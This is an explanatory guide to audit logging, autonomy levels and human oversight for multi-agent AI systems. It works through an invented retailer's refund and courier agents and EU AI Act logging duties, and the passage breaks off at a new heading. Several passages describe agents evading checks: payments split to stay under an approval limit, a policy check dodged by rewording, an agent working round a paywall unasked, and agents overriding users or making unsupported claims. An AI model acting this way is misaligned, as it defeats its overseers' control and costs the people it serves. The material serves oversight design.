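# Audit Logging and Human Oversight Across Multiple AI Agents

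## Agents, audit logs and human oversight explained

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can also issue a refund, change a program or write to a customer. Many organisations now run several agents at once, often from different vendors, and the agents pass work to one another. Audit logging means recording what these agents do so that other people can check it later. Human oversight is how people approve, watch, review and stop what agents do. It depends on audit logging because reviewers can judge only recorded actions, and the logs lead to changes only if someone with authority reads them.

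Groups of agents vary widely in size. A shop may have three agents, while *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 at the AI company Anthropic. That team reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using general tools, a shared database and layered safety controls.

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which examined how society could find out who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. The paper assessed three measures: identifiers that tell other parties which agent they are dealing with, real-time monitoring that flags bad behaviour as it happens, and activity logs for investigating afterwards. It drew on older practice, such as the rules for monitoring financial traders. It did not call for immediate adoption, partly because a detailed log of an agent's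 work can reveal a lot about its user's life.

### One refund, from request to result

Take an invented retailer that runs three agents and has regular dealings with a fourth.

| Agent | Who runs it | What it does | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | The retailer | Drafts replies to customers | Staff send every reply |
| Coding agent | The retailer | Proposes 40 software changes a day | An engineer approves each change |
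| Refund agent | The retailer | Makes 1,200 refunds a day | Only above 200 euros per refund |
| Claims agent | A courier company | Messages the refund agent about parcels | The retailer cannot see its log |

Suppose a customer writes to a retailer to say that a 45-euro kettle arrived cracked. The message goes first to the harness, the program that runs a model as an agent. The harness builds a prompt from the retailer's instructions, a description of each tool the model may use and the customer's message, then sends it to the model.

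The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and the values to use with it, such as an identity check on a particular customer number. The model produces only text and cannot check an identity or move money itself, so the harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model may then request the refund, and after that a confirmation to the customer. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. Bolin (2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and notes that a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

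Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The harness usually writes the audit log because the tool calls pass through it.

The agent's closing message is one of two other things easily mistaken for a record of the run. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is everything the agent produced and received, from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. A flight-booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the test is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Likewise, whether the customer got 45 euros can be checked only in the payment system.

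The other is the running conversation between harness and model. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation grows past a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Part of that version is encrypted, so the user can't read it. This is a sensible way to keep an agent working, but anyone who wants the full history has to save it separately.

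Agents can also hand tasks to other agents, called sub-agents. For example, the refund agent might pass the customer's photograph to a sub-agent for an opinion on the damage. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows for this by defining an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. Sub-agents complicate both recording and control. Each one can malfunction or be attacked, and stopping an agent may mean stopping its sub-agents too. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there was no good way to tell when an agent had created a sub-agent.

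The courier's claims agent takes its instructions from the courier, so it is the refund agent's peer, not its sub-agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They struggle when they meet as long-lived peers with their own goals and no hierarchy between them.

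### Debugging logs, audit logs and audit trails

A log is a series of entries, each recording one event. Developers keep debugging logs to find faults. In the kettle example, a debugging log might show that the payment service took four seconds to respond and that the harness had to try twice. The developers can delete some or all of these entries once the fault is fixed, since nobody else depends on them.

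An audit log is the set of entries that one component keeps so that others can later check what it did. In the kettle example, the agent's entry would record the refund, the amount, the customer, the time and the permission under which the agent acted. An audit trail links the entries from every component involved, so that a reader can see how an outcome came about. The trail for the kettle refund runs from the customer's message through the identity check and the refund to the payment system's entry. It also includes a manager's decision to let the agent pay up to 200 euros on its own.

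The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) roughly distinguishes audit logs from audit trails. It defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, and an *audit trail* as a record that also lets someone reconstruct a sequence of events "from inception to final result". However, the glossary collects definitions from several documents, and one of its definitions of an audit trail hardly differs from that of an audit log.

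The manager's decision should be in the audit trail because technical records alone seldom explain an outcome. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was live, which instructions it had, who approved its release and whether anyone made an emergency change. In many organisations, they argue, those facts are scattered across development tools, configuration files and email threads. Developers' tools track data and code well but are poor at recording who agreed to what. They propose logging approvals and waivers as separate events alongside the technical ones.

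Their scheme follows a model through its training, release and monitoring. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out what an agent does once it is running, including its tool calls, hand-overs to sub-agents and retries after a refusal. The retailer needs a record of the run to trace how the money left, and a record of the approvals to find out why the agent was in a position to send it.

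### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues also distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often confuse. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether the system complied with policy and who answers for it if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for that judgement. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence and checking them against the rules.

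In one example, an office agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The log may well show the database query and the email but omit that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a reworded version on the second attempt. Without a record of those steps, even an excellent auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or evaded the check.

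Nian and colleagues conclude that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This follows almost directly from their definition of accountability. The retailer could still take responsibility in a cruder sense, by agreeing to pay for whatever its agents get wrong. Customers might be content with that, but the retailer would keep paying without learning which agent, rule or person to correct.

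In principle, AI agents should be easier to audit than human employees. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers can design agents to record their own activity in detail automatically, which employees do not do, and that this makes agents' actions in some ways more legible than people's. It still finds visibility into agents limited, because they operate too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring, and much of their inner working remains opaque. Nian and colleagues add that existing tools often fail to record errors, retries, approvals and hand-overs. These gaps in the records can be fixed, and they set out five conditions that an auditable system has to meet.

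### Oversight before, during and after the act

A person can approve an action before it happens, usually through an approval gate, where the action waits until someone allows or refuses it. Aegis, one system that Nian and colleagues describe, intercepts each call from the model to a tool and either allows it, blocks it, or marks it as pending and sends it to a human reviewer. Approval is the only form of oversight in which a person can prevent the harm entirely. However, it requires a person's attention every time, and work stops while the agent waits.

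Real-time monitoring means following an agent's behaviour as it happens and intervening when something looks wrong. Because agents act quickly, software does most of the monitoring and alerts a person. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing unusually large transactions until the user confirms them, much as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud. Monitoring can work without a stored log, which helps when customers do not want their data kept. But it catches only problems that a monitor can recognise immediately, such as the use of a forbidden tool or a breached spending cap.

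Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards can catch problems that earlier checks miss. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens and hires staff over a long period. Bias might become visible only when a reviewer looks at a year of its decisions together. A reviewer has time to compare decisions and ask questions, but by then the agent has already acted, for example by sending an email or making a payment.

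The organisation decides which form of oversight applies to each action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator down to observer, and argues that it is a design choice separate from capability. An organisation can therefore require even a very capable agent to ask before every step.

The retailer based its choices largely on volume. An engineer can in principle read 40 changes in a day, but approving 1,200 refunds at two minutes each would take 40 hours of work every day. The refund agent therefore acts alone on small sums, and the retailer has to rely on monitoring and later review. If all 1,200 refunds were at the limit, the agent would pay out 240,000 euros a day without human approval.

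### Trust boundaries and the gaps between agents

The retailer could in principle inspect everything described so far. It cannot inspect what happens across a trust boundary, a line across which one party cannot see or control what the other does. One such boundary lies between the retailer and the courier, but there are also boundaries within a single agent's work. Chan and colleagues point out that the company running an agent generally has access to everything it produces, while the supplier of a tool sees only the requests that reach that tool.

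Controls on an agent may not cover the outside tools it uses. Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections the tool can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits. An organisation may therefore have a tightly restricted agent that hands a task to a tool with no restrictions.

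Keeping logs on both sides of a boundary does not by itself produce an audit trail. Nian and colleagues describe agent A giving a task to agent B, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call but not that A started the task, so B appears to be the origin of a request it was only passing along. When several vendors are involved, each may hold only part of the trace, and copying an agent's output into a report or support ticket often removes the record of its source.

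Good behaviour by each agent would not close the gap either. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from three companies on everyday shared tasks, such as splitting a budget or placing a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. The users were simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in real firms, but they suggest that checking agents one at a time misses some problems. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects institutions to develop just as unevenly, with a few platforms governing their own agents tightly and nobody able to settle disputes between them.

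The gap costs the retailer 900 euros when the courier's claims agent sends the refund agent a false claim for that amount. The refund agent pays it as five refunds of 180 euros. Each refund is under the 200-euro limit, so nobody is asked to approve it.

A monitor that checked each refund separately would have found five ordinary payments among 1,200, but one that added up the refunds for each claim would have caught the problem at the second payment, when the total reached 360 euros. The refund agent broke a rule only if the limit is worded to apply to each claim rather than each refund, and an auditor can establish that breach only if the log entries link the five payments to the same claim. If the harness kept the incoming messages, the retailer can find out whether the claims agent asked for five payments or the refund agent split the sum unprompted. Only the courier's log could show why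 the claims agent sent a false claim and whether a person at the courier told it to, and the retailer cannot see that log.

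## Listing the agents and setting their levels of autonomy

The retailer can't log or supervise an agent it doesn't know about, so the work starts with a list of agents. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports near-unanimous agreement among practitioners that an organisation needs to know which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. The practitioners also wanted a card for each agent, like a nutrition label, showing its autonomy level (how much it may do without a person), the tools it connects to, and evidence that it can reach only the data it needs.

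### What goes in the inventory

Here are two entries from the retailer's inventory, one for its own refund agent and one for the courier's claims agent.

| Field | Refund agent | Claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service | A contact at the courier |
| Vendor, model and version | Recorded, with the date of the last update | Unknown |
| Tools | Identity check, refund, customer message | Unknown |
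| Credentials | Its own account at the payment service | A key to the retailer's message channel |
| Data | Orders, contact details, photographs | Parcel records; the rest unknown |
| Agents it may call | A sub-agent that examines photographs | The refund agent |
| Who controls its log | The retailer | The courier |

The owner should be a named person with the authority to change the agent or switch it off. The version matters because a vendor can update a model, and so change the agent's behaviour, without renaming the product. The list of other agents that each agent may call is easy to leave out, but it shows that the claims agent can access the retailer's money through another agent, even though it has no payment credentials of its own.

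Each agent also needs its own credentials. Riley (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*, reports that 53% of organisations log agent activity under a developer's identity or access token. After an incident, investigators at these organisations must first work out which actions a person took and which an agent took.

The claims agent belongs in the inventory even though half its entry is blank, because the blanks show what the retailer needs to ask the courier. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who governs the agents. One organisation may govern them all, several may share an agreed set of rules, or the agents may meet in the open with no central authority. The retailer can change its own three agents as it likes, but it needs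 an agreement with the courier to change the fourth.

### Finding agents that nobody listed

Most organisations seem to have incomplete lists of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they had not known about, although 68% reported high confidence in their visibility of agents. The unknown agents were most often in internal automation and scripting (51%) and on language model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Without one, agents that are no longer needed can keep their permissions for a long time.

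The figures are even starker in the newer survey that Riley describes, which covered 2,800 security staff and executives in ten countries. In the past year 99% had found ungoverned AI, and only 9% could discover and classify it automatically. Both surveys have a commercial sponsor. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the first and helped write its questions, and the second comes from the security company Palo Alto Networks. "Ungoverned AI" also covers more than agents, and respondents could answer yes if they had found a single forgotten script. The figures are decent evidence that lists of agents have gaps, but they don't show what share of agents is missing.

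Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain why the obvious ways of finding unlisted agents fall short on work computers. Network monitoring cannot detect a model that runs on the laptop. A list of installed software misses a home-made script of a few dozen lines. Watching for suspicious behaviour doesn't work well either, because many ordinary programs also hold a connection to a remote service and run commands.

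Their own Windows detector combines several clues: which AI service a program contacts, whether it also runs commands, its configuration files, what is installed and what has run before. They tested it five times on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and a set of ordinary programs. Two rules based on behaviour alone wrongly flagged every harmless program built to act like an agent. The detector flagged none of these programs and found every agent in most runs, but each scan caught an intermittently active agent only about a third of the time. It scans hourly, and if scans were independent, six in a row would still miss such an agent about 9% of the time. The detector does not cover agents that run in the cloud.

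For those, an organisation can search its monitoring data. In *AI Trust OS* (2026), a scheduled program compares the source of every trace record with the inventory. When it finds an unlisted source, it creates an entry marked as pending review and asks an administrator to assign an owner. This method only finds agents that already send traces somewhere, so the retailer would want to run both kinds of search.

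### Five roles for the user

After listing an agent, the retailer has to decide how freely it may act. Scales for this predate language models, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines five levels named after the user's role, and several later works have adopted them.

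| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps when asked | Plans and directs all the work |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the plan and take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads, and asks for advice and preferences | Can pause it and request changes, but not take over directly |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Allows or refuses those actions |
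| L5 | Observer | Decides everything itself | Can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

The essay follows one research task through all five levels. When an L2 agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether to get access or skip the article. An L4 agent asks for a password if there is a login screen and otherwise moves on. An L5 agent looks for a way around the obstacle without asking anyone.

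In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) sketched a different scale for the Cloud Security Alliance, based on what a person approves. At level 0, the AI only gives information. A person approves every action at level 1 and a whole plan at level 2. At level 3, the agent acts alone within fixed boundaries and passes anything beyond them to a person. At level 4, people only monitor the agent and step in when something looks wrong. At level 5, the agent sets its own goals, and Reavis considers this level unsuitable for any business today.

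The same agent can rank very differently on the two scales. The retailer's coding agent decides for itself what to change and then waits for an engineer's approval, which puts it at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, the second-highest level, but at level 1 on Reavis's, the second-lowest. An inventory that records "level 4" without naming the scale is therefore nearly useless. Reavis's scale arguably suits a firm worried mainly about payments better, and the refund agent, with its 200-euro limit, fits level 3 almost exactly. Feng and colleagues' five user roles better describe what a person can still do while the agent works.

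### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body should certify an agent's level. The certificate would state the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the level claimed. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers and agents could then read it. If the developer added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the certificate would need renewing.

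The essay suggests testing each agent with a user on standby. The user offers no help in the first round, and an agent that passes counts as L5. If it fails, the user starts approving and rejecting actions, then giving advice, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed.

This test does not fit well with the essay's argument that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. Suppose a developer builds a very capable agent to ask before each payment. If the harness forces it to ask, the agent stalls in the first round and correctly gets a lower level. If the agent merely tends to ask, it may finish the task alone and count as L5. So the test detects a design limit only if software enforces it. Reavis similarly insists on enforcement because a policy that confines an agent to test systems is useless if the agent can still access live ones.

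The retailer cannot inspect the courier's claims agent, but a certificate could help. The retailer might learn from it that the agent sends claims without anyone at the courier approving them. The retailer would still not know whether any particular claim was true.

### One level per agent, or one per type of action

If each agent has a single level of autonomy, a manager can understand it at a glance, a certificate can include it, and nobody can escape scrutiny by classifying an action as a type that gets less oversight.

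It works badly for the refund agent, though. If staff had to approve everything, they would face the 40 hours of daily work calculated earlier. If they approved nothing, an 800-euro refund would go out as freely as a 10-euro one. The retailer already treats the two differently, so a single label would just hide the rule that matters most. Setting a level for each type of action puts that rule on the page:

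| Refund agent's action | Level | Person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | L5 | Can read the log |
| Refund up to 200 euros in total on one claim | L5 | Monitors and reviews later |
| Decide a claim where the photograph is unclear | L3 | Gives the agent an opinion |
| Refund that takes a claim above 200 euros | L4 | Allows or refuses it |

Some evidence suggests that autonomy does vary this way. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine people who had built an AI model used their own five-level scale to rate how independently agents worked on 11 kinds of task. Agents reached the fourth level when running experiments and deploying the model, but only the second when designing its architecture. These ratings are a team's opinions of its own work, but they vary widely. Many organisations also vary autonomy by risk. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and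 reviewed riskier ones, and only 13% reported fully autonomous agents.

Reavis worries that varying the level by action could make a scale unwieldy, and it would if the retailer listed every tool call. A few types of action, grouped by consequence, should be enough. The second row caps the total for each claim, so splitting a payment, as happened with the courier's claim, would no longer avoid approval. The section on approvals covers how to set the limits.

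Some critics would say that five levels are too coarse even for single actions. An agent that reads new legislation all night and one that makes payments all night are both L5, but only the second can lose money. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) add a second scale for what an agent can affect. It runs from reasoning over text it has been given, through read-only access and changes that are easy to undo, up to payments and other actions that are costly to reverse. The agent reading legislation scores high on autonomy but low on the second scale, which they consider acceptable even under strict rules, while high scores on both scales are the hardest to justify.

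The second scale answers most of the objection, but it still puts a 5-euro refund in the same category as a 5,000-euro one and doesn't account for volume. Safin and Balta describe their comparison of positions on the two scales as qualitative, so nobody should use it to calculate a risk score. The retailer can write the sums and daily totals next to the level.

### When agents with different levels work together

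Suppose the retailer lets its drafting assistant ask the refund agent for refunds. Staff still read and send every reply, but they see the draft only after the money has gone. An employee who reads "we have refunded your 45 euros" can change only the wording of the email, so the drafting assistant is less closely supervised than it looks.

Safin and Balta note that handing a task to a sub-agent raises the autonomy of the whole system, because another agent now does what a person might have done. Delegation also makes errors harder to attribute. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats delegation as a separate power. The fourth of its five levels lets an agent act alone within set bounds, and only the fifth lets it pass some of that authority to others. Under such a scheme, the retailer could let an agent make payments but not delegate them to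 another agent.

The five-role scale explicitly allows an agent's user to be another agent, which can leave people out of the approval process. Suppose the retailer makes a new planning agent the approver for refunds above 200 euros. The refund agent would still be L4 because its approver could refuse each large payment, but no person would see those payments. On Reavis's scale, this would not count as approval because the approver must be human.

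The retailer also cannot rely on the receiving agent to object. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request from a person or another agent. When the claims agent asked for 900 euros, it was acting as the refund agent's user.

It is tempting to give a chain of agents one overall level, but neither the lowest nor the highest level in it works.

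| Chain | Levels | Does a person see the payment in time to refuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant asks refund agent for 45 euros | L2, then L5 | No |
| Claims agent asks refund agent for 180 euros | Unknown, then L5 | No |
| Refund agent proposes 900 euros, planning agent approves | L4 | No |
| Photograph sub-agent gives its opinion, refund agent proposes 900 euros, manager approves | L5, then L4 | Yes |

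The level of autonomy that matters most is the one at the consequential action, where money moves, data leaves the company or a message goes out. A chain has human oversight there if a person sees that action, with the real amount and recipient, and can still refuse it. Judging each chain by its lowest level would make the first look well supervised, though nobody checks the payment, while judging by the highest would make the last look unsupervised, though a manager decides. Supervision elsewhere in the chain may catch other mistakes, but it doesn't let anyone stop the payment.

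### How much autonomy people grant in practice

An inventory records how much autonomy each agent is meant to have, which may differ from how much people give it in practice. The best data on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including those in its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

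Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That is plausible, but Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people let it run. The interruption rate also can't show whether users stopped the actions that most needed stopping. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical details or corrections, and they also did so because the agent was slow or doing too much.

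Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls made by its customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because the model used to classify the calls sometimes misclassified calls with no human involvement as having some. Involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on very simple ones (87%).

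A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. A prompt from someone with expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Both studies cover one company's models, and the session data are mostly about software, which people can test by running the code. A refund clerk has no equivalent test.

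Outside software, the evidence comes mainly from surveys and product descriptions. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies. More than half said their teams' AI could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. These answers reflect managers' beliefs about their own teams. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, found that an agent's level can also change between setup and use. On many business platforms, a person builds the agent step by step at L1 or L2, but the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by an event such as an incoming email.

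The retailer therefore can't set a level once and assume it still holds a year later. An engineer who approved every change in January may have switched on automatic approval by June without anyone updating the inventory. The inventory should record the approval setting actually in use, and its owner should compare that setting with the intended level regularly and after every update.

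## Finding the legal duties and standards that apply

After finishing the inventory, the retailer can check which laws apply to each agent. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has detailed rules on logging and human oversight, but most of them cover only "high-risk" systems. A company's duties also depend on whether it is a provider, which supplies an AI system, or a deployer, which uses one under its own authority. A company that builds an agent and runs it under its own name is both.

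The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, the duties now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The regulation did not change the articles on logging, oversight and log retention, so companies can already prepare for them.

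Systems in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent may not stay exempt for long, because vendors often replace the model behind it. Whether a new model counts as a significant design change is unclear.

### Logging and oversight duties

The European Commission publishes the text of the Act on its AI Act Service Desk. The most relevant provisions are *Article 12* on logging, *Article 14* on human oversight, *Article 25* on the supply chain and *Article 26* on deployers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces another, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, which covers providers.

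Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people spot risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after its release, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The article specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a hiring system, for example, must work out for itself which events to record.

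Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight must match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. The autonomy levels in the retailer's inventory will help with this, although the Act does not adopt a specific scale.

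The deployer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe the division of responsibility for automation bias between provider and deployer as asymmetric. A provider can display a warning on the screen, but only the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer must handle in an hour.

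Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately, starting with the provider. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must tell job applicants when such a system helps make decisions about them.

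IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies against using an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, the decisions they may make, what triggers an intervention, who to alert next, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

### Logs under the deployer's control

Providers and deployers must both keep the logs that a high-risk system generates. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months may well be too short for hiring, since in Chan and colleagues' example of a hiring agent, bias became visible only across a year of decisions.

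Under both duties, each party must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and the Act does not define control.

Suppose the retailer rents a hiring agent that runs on the vendor's servers. The vendor stores the full log, and the retailer can see the past 30 days of entries on a dashboard. The vendor clearly controls the log and must keep it. If the retailer can export the entries, it arguably controls those too and should save copies before they disappear from the dashboard. If it can only view them, Article 26 probably doesn't require it to keep them.

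This gives deployers a poor incentive, since the less log access they negotiate, the less they have to store. Their duties to monitor the system and report incidents weaken that incentive, because they can hardly do either without the log.

Some logs may fall outside both duties. If the hiring agent uses an outside tool to check qualifications, the tool's supplier may hold the only record of what the check returned. Neither the vendor nor the retailer would then control that record, and these articles require the supplier to keep it only if the supplier is a provider or deployer of a high-risk system.

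Even when control is clear, companies may struggle to show that they comply. According to the IAPP, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### The draft logging standards

Article 12 specifies little about what logs must contain, so much of the detail will come from standards. Standards are voluntary, but once the EU lists a European standard in its Official Journal as "harmonised" with the Act, authorities presume that a system following it meets the requirements the standard covers.

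Two drafts deal with logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), has gone to a vote. It groups the events that trigger a log entry under system operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. For the refund agent, these might be a payment, an alert about unusual spending and a manager's refusal. The draft separates required from recommended information and covers third parties' access to logs. Nian and colleagues found that existing tools often fail to record approvals, and making human oversight a trigger would help address this.

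The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 ties levels of traceability to the kind of harm a system could cause. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft also distinguishes changes inside the system, such as to its performance or data, from changes around it, such as to its users or environment. It covers how to use risk management to choose events to log, which events deployers need for monitoring, and what the instructions for use should contain.

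*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, while the draft European standard refers to it and maps its own requirements to the Act. The presumption of conformity comes from that mapping, so a vendor that advertises compliance with ISO/IEC 24970 alone can't claim the presumption on that basis.

Smith reported in June 2026 that neither standard was final. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, while prEN 18229-1 was at the earlier enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests publication in 2026 but doesn't confirm it. The entry lists only a planned number for the German version and shows the December 2025 draft for sale. The retailer can use both drafts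 to plan its logs, but it should check their status before writing either into a contract.

### Guidance from Singapore and NIST

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Under the framework, organisations should limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help end users act responsibly. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, and regular checks that the oversight works. It also recommends testing agents together as well as separately, a step that the AI Act's articles on logging and oversight do not mention.

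In the United States, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents. In it, the centre asked, among other things, how agents could keep tamper-proof logs and how to tie an agent's action to the person who authorised it. Those questions apply directly to the retailer's 900-euro loss, but the paper does not set requirements.

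| Text | Does it bind the retailer? | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19, 25 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Duties to log, oversee and keep records |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | No, unless a contract requires it | Choosing events and information to log |
| prEN 18229-1 | No, but following it may later bring a presumption of conformity | Meeting Article 12 |
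| Singapore's framework | No | Planning controls for agents |
| NIST's work on agents | No | Following future standards on identity and logging |

A contract can make a voluntary text binding. For example, the retailer could require its vendors to follow Singapore's advice on testing agents together, even if the retailer never does business in Singapore.

### The refund agent is probably not high-risk

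Annex III is an exhaustive list of specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. The essential services include credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding on public benefits, but not retail refunds. The refund agent therefore probably isn't high-risk. The amount it pays out doesn't matter, because the Act's high-risk categories are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not the retailer from its own losses.

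The vendor's marketing could complicate this. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool presented as suitable for almost any purpose counts as high-risk unless the vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the marketing promotes such uses. Read literally, this could make the retailer the deployer of a high-risk system even if it uses the tool only to refund kettles. That would be an odd result for rules based on intended purpose. The retailer should ask its vendor to state the tool's classification in writing.

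The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July.

A new use could also change whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* examples include a courier that uses AI to track parcels and alert an employee to problems. That system falls outside the high-risk category for managing workers because it doesn't evaluate them. However, a system that assigns shifts using workers' punctuality and customer ratings is high-risk. If the retailer used an AI system to score its service staff from the refund agent's log, the scoring system would probably be high-risk even though the refund agent was not.

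Some rules apply to the refund agent anyway. If an AI system deals directly with people, its provider must make sure they know it is AI, unless that is obvious. The retailer must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although the 2026 amendments make clear that it need not guarantee any particular level. Data protection law covers the customer data in the log and restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a 45-euro refund might not meet that threshold, but closing a customer's account for suspected fraud could. The law firm DLA Piper sees the AI Act and data protection law converging on similar expectations for human oversight. It recommends recording and analysing each time a person overrides the system.

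None of this makes the Act's six-month logging duty apply to the refund agent, but the retailer still needs the log to find out how it lost 900 euros.

### A hiring process split among three agents

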